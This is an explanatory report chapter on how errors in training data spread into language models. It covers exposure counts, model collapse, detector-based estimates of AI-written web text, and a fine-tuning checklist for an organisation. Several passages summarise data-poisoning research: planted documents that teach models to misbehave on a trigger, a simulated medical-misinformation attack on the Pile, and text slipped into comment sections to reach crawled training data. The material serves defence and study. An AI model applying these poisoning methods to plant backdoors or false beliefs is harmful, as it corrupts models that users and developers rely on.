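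*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) added invented facts to the training text of small models. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply over roughly the first 300 exposures to a fact and levelled off at around 1,000. Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found a similar pattern with invented biographies. Models stored about two bits of information per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only one after 100.

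Copying therefore affects training as well as readers. If authors repeat the 30 per cent figure in 300 documents, a model trained on those documents is exposed to it 300 times. Rewording makes this worse. *Facts in Stats* describes experiments in which models could answer questions about a fact after further training only if their original training data had stated it in several different wordings, which is what authors supply when they paraphrase a false claim.

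Larger models may learn an error from fewer copies. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked about 8,900 of them. Accuracy rose with both the size of the model and the number of scholarly works on the topic. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was about 0.08 higher for topics with ten times as many works and, within Meta's Llama family, about 0.22 higher for models ten times as large. Applying this to errors assumes that the same pattern holds for false claims.

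How often a fact appears in training data only partly determines whether a model learns it. In *LMEnt* (2025), models forgot some facts that appeared more than 1,000 times and learned some that appeared ten times or fewer. No fixed number of false documents is safe, either. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that nearly the same number of planted documents could teach models of very different sizes to misbehave in response to a trigger, even though the largest trained on 20 times more clean text. This result may not apply to ordinary errors, because a false fact usually has to compete with documents that state the true one.

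### False claims planted in training data

In the best-known study of medical misinformation in training data, Alber and colleagues (2025) deliberately planted the misinformation in a simulated attack on the Pile, a popular training dataset. According to NYU Langone, where the team works, corrupting 0.001 per cent of the data made harmful medical answers significantly more likely, and standard medical benchmarks did not detect the affected models. In a simulation, comparing answers with a database of known medical relationships caught 91.9 per cent of the malicious content.

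Although 0.001 per cent sounds tiny, in a training set of a trillion tokens it is ten million tokens, or 10,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each, all aimed at chosen topics. Accidental errors are rarely so concentrated. The study shows how little text a deliberate attacker might need, but it doesn't measure the damage careless reports do.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the proportion of false statements instead. They continued training four small models on statements about 52 facts, written in the style of news, forum posts and other kinds of text, and then measured how often the models favoured the false answer.

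| Share of training statements that were false | How often models favoured the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55% |

(The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50 to 100 per cent, which its own results contradict.)

The first column corresponds roughly to the contamination share. That share was 43 per cent in the earlier example of 100 documents, which began with the wrong falls report and had an evidence-checking rate of 20 per cent. Churina and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained on many claims contaminated to that degree might get about a quarter of them wrong. This is only a rough guide, because their models trained only on the test statements, while an organisation's files cover many subjects.

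### Correct answers and wrong decisions

Asking a model about a fact does not always reveal what it has learned. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested eight models trained on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital 96 to 100 per cent of the time. A fixed program then chose the capital from eight cards, using only a model's answers to yes-or-no questions such as whether the capital was among four named cities. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements.

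A model could also favour the true answer but still make choices based on the false one. In one test, the smallest model still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases produced 26 of the 63 choices that switched from the true capital to the false one. Training the models on the truth afterwards restored their direct answers but not the decisions based on them.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts falsely claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related matters and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. After training on 100 passages from the posts, a model produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the prompts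 did not mention arson.

The wording mattered more than the number. When the researchers changed the count in the posts to 24 but kept the misleading language about arrests, models still asserted the arrests. They did so in 2 to 8 of 12 answers, depending on the training run, so the exact rate is uncertain. But anyone correcting a wrong figure in a document should also rewrite the sentence around it.

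This experiment covers more of the path from one document to another than the others do, but it starts with social media posts and ends with a test prompt. No published study appears to have followed an error from an unchecked AI-written report into a trained model and then into a new report. An organisation could test this on a small scale by training two copies of a model, one on its files as they are and one on the same files with known errors corrected. It could then have staff write reports with each copy and count how many of those errors appear in the reports.

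### The disease that chatbots did not need to learn

Some errors blamed on training data may have come from live web search. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Her team described it in two blog posts and two preprints in 2024. The preprints included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that the entire paper was made up.

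Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT were treating an invented disease as real in April 2024. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström attributes this mainly to Common Crawl, but notes that chatbots also take in live information from the internet.

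Those early answers more likely came from live search than from training data. The first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024 and the first preprint in late April. Developers usually stop collecting training text months before they release a model, so there was little time for either to reach a chatbot through training. Copilot was also part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Microsoft says the current version can send Bing a short query and use the results.

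Later answers could have come from a web search or from what the model learned in training. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* found that chatbots are inconsistent about when they search, and Osmanovic Thunström reported no test that separated the two sources. One such test would be to ask the same model with search switched off. The difference matters because taking down a web page can stop a chatbot from finding it, but does not remove anything the model has already learned.

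### How repeated training can lose variety

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to the effects of training models on the output of earlier models. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes the usual sequence: a model trains on real data and generates new data, the next model trains on that new data, and the process repeats.

Repeated copying can lose information even without AI. Suppose a store holds 100 documents, each making a different point. Somebody picks a document at random, copies it, puts it back, and does this 100 times. The copies then replace the originals, and the process repeats. Each original has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, chance of never being picked, so about 63 points survive the first round. About 47 survive the second, and about 16 are left after ten. A lost point cannot return, and points found in only one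 or two documents are the most likely to disappear.

This process favours neither true nor false claims. If five of the 100 documents contain the same false claim, its average share stays at 5 per cent. In the long run, the claim has a 95 per cent chance of disappearing and a 5 per cent chance of appearing in every document. Model collapse is therefore a poor explanation for why a particular error spreads.

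Real models do more than copy documents. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error. A finite sample misses rare cases, as in the example. A model may also be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best fit the model is capable of.

### Adding to old data or replacing it

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. In practice, new web pages mostly join older ones. The same example shows why this matters. Let variety be the chance that two randomly picked documents make different points, where the same document may come up twice. With n documents in each batch, the average effect of one round is

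replacing the old batch: variety × (1 − 1/n)

adding to the old batches: variety × (1 − 1/(nk²)),

where k is the number of batches in the pool after the addition. A new batch has less and less influence as the pool grows. The sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on never exceeds 0.65, so with n at 100 the total loss never exceeds about 0.65 per cent.

| Rounds | Variety left if each batch replaces the last | Variety left if each batch joins the pool |
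|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 99.4% |

Researchers still disagree about how well accumulation, which means keeping the original data as AI-generated data is added, protects real models from collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persisted when real and AI-generated data were mixed, and another paper's argument that accumulation only delays collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. It also describes a 2026 finding that biased selection of samples can speed up collapse.

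Some of the disagreement is about how to define collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. After ten rounds of adding copies, the pool in the example holds 1,100 documents but still contains only 100 different points. It has lost almost no variety, so the problem looks large only when the pool is compared with 1,100 documents written by people.

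The experiments also make different assumptions about future training data. *SIGMA* (2026) keeps both the size of the training set and its share of real text fixed. In *ForTIFAI* (2025), the training set grows and gains fresh human text in every round, but the human share falls. This is closer to the web, where people still write. Total collapse looks avoidable if developers keep their old data and go on adding human text, although they may gain less from each extra page than they used to. However, keeping old data for its variety also keeps its errors in the training set.

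### How much of the web is AI-written

It would help to know the human share of new web text, but nobody can measure it directly. Researchers have to run a detector on a sample of pages and correct for its mistakes. The formula for imperfect checkers in a sampling audit, rearranged, gives

AI-written share = (flagged share − f)/(d − f),

where d and f are the fractions of AI-written and human-written pages that the detector flags. Suppose that it flags 30 per cent of all pages.

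| AI pages caught (d) | Human pages wrongly flagged (f) | Estimated AI-written share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 29% |
| 90% | 15% | 20% |
| 60% | 5% | 45% |

The same count could therefore mean anything from a fifth to nearly half. A detector's published error rates are of limited help because they may not hold for edited text or new models. Estimates also depend on whether they cover new pages or all pages, and on how they classify human drafts that AI has polished. A percentage is of little use without these details, and even an exact one would not show what share of claims are false.

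### Filtering, removing duplicates and using old archives

Filters work best on errors with a distinctive form. A developer could remove every page that contains "vegetative electron microscopy", but Snoswell and colleagues note that this would also remove articles explaining the mistake. A keyword filter cannot distinguish a false figure of 30 per cent from a correct one. Churina and colleagues note that existing filters target problems such as spam and toxic language, so a plausible false statement can pass.

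Trusting reputable websites also has a weakness, because their pages can include comments from the public. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that text planted in public comment sections could get through web crawling and filtering into training data. A comment has the same web address as the article above it, so a filter that rates whole sites may accept both.

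Removing duplicates reduces the number of times a copied error appears in training data. This should help most where people paste a lot of text, as they do in hospital notes. But software that looks for identical passages misses paraphrases, which seem to be the copies models learn from best. For claims that could do serious harm, the people preparing the data should group documents by what they claim as well as by wording.

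An archive of web pages collected before 2023 excludes nearly all chatbot text. Common Crawl has collected pages since 2007, so plenty of older material is available. The collection date is the one that matters, because people can edit a page without changing the date shown on it. Such an archive provides varied human writing, but it still contains factual errors. GPT-3 learned its nonsense phrase from text collected by 2020, and most of the quotation errors that Baethge and Jergas counted are older than ChatGPT. The archive also contains nothing about recent events.

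### Source weights and labels

Developers can give good sources more weight by showing them to the model more often. Allen-Zhu and Li tested the effect of repetition when seven-eighths of the training text was junk. When the model saw each useful fact 100 times, the junk cut its capacity for useful knowledge to a twentieth. With 300 exposures, capacity fell only to a third, and with 1,000 the loss was small. However, giving a source more weight also repeats any errors it contains.

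Labeling useful passages achieved much of the benefit of repeating them more often. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful passage, the model's capacity at 100 exposures fell to a half instead of a twentieth. They did not tell the model that the token marked useful text. They compare the token to a web address such as wikipedia.org.

Later researchers tried this on ordinary web text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), each document's source address came before its text for the first 90 per cent of training and was left out for the last 10 per cent, so that the finished model would work without it. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs*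 (2025) then found that fine-grained quality scores helped about as much as addresses, but that using both added no further benefit.

These results are promising, but they concern how efficiently models learn, not whether they reject false claims. Allen-Zhu and Li's junk data was useless but did not contradict the useful facts. It is also unclear whether a simple label such as "checked" or "not checked" would be enough. Allen-Zhu and Li's single token worked well in an artificial setting, but coarse labels did little on real text. An organisation that wants to rely on such labels should test them on claims it knows to be false.

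### Before fine-tuning on an organisation's own files

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of documents. The care authority might fine-tune a model to write in its house style, but if the authority used everything in its document store, the model would train on the falls report and every document that repeats its errors. Before fine-tuning, the authority should take the following steps.

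1. Ask whether the model needs to train on the files at all. If it searches them instead, staff can correct a passage and the next answer can use the correction. A false claim learned in training is harder to remove, as Tian and Rizoiu's results show.
2. Choose documents that somebody has checked, and add the original evidence. Leave out unchecked AI-written drafts, old versions and anything subject to a recall, and audit a random sample of the claims that remain.
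3. Search for conflicting versions of important claims. If some documents give 30 per cent and others give 12, somebody should open the trial and correct the wrong ones, including any misleading words around the figure.
4. Remove repeated passages and standard paragraphs, so that the most copied text does not get the most weight.
5. Save the exact training set and record which model used it. If somebody later finds another error, the authority can then treat the model as one of the copies to recall.
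6. Train a second model on similar files without the suspected errors, for comparison. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's tests, training on false capitals lowered a model's score on a general knowledge benchmark by 4.4 points, but training on true capitals lowered it by almost as much. The benchmark would not have shown which model had learned the false facts.
7. Test the finished model on ordinary work as well as direct questions. Ask it for a briefing on falls without mentioning sensors, and see whether the 30 per cent figure appears. Tests halfway through training are not enough, because Churina and colleagues found that models often switched to the false answer abruptly.
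8. Next year, start again from the original model and the full archive of checked documents. Training last year's model on its own reports would repeat the conditions that lead to collapse.

An organisation has much less control over models that other companies train. Many developers do not say exactly what data they use, so the organisation can only test the models' answers. It can, however, make its published corrections harder to miss. Training software, like document search, often cuts text into short pieces, such as the 512-token windows that Allen-Zhu and Li used. The correction should therefore stand next to the false claim and state the right figure in full.
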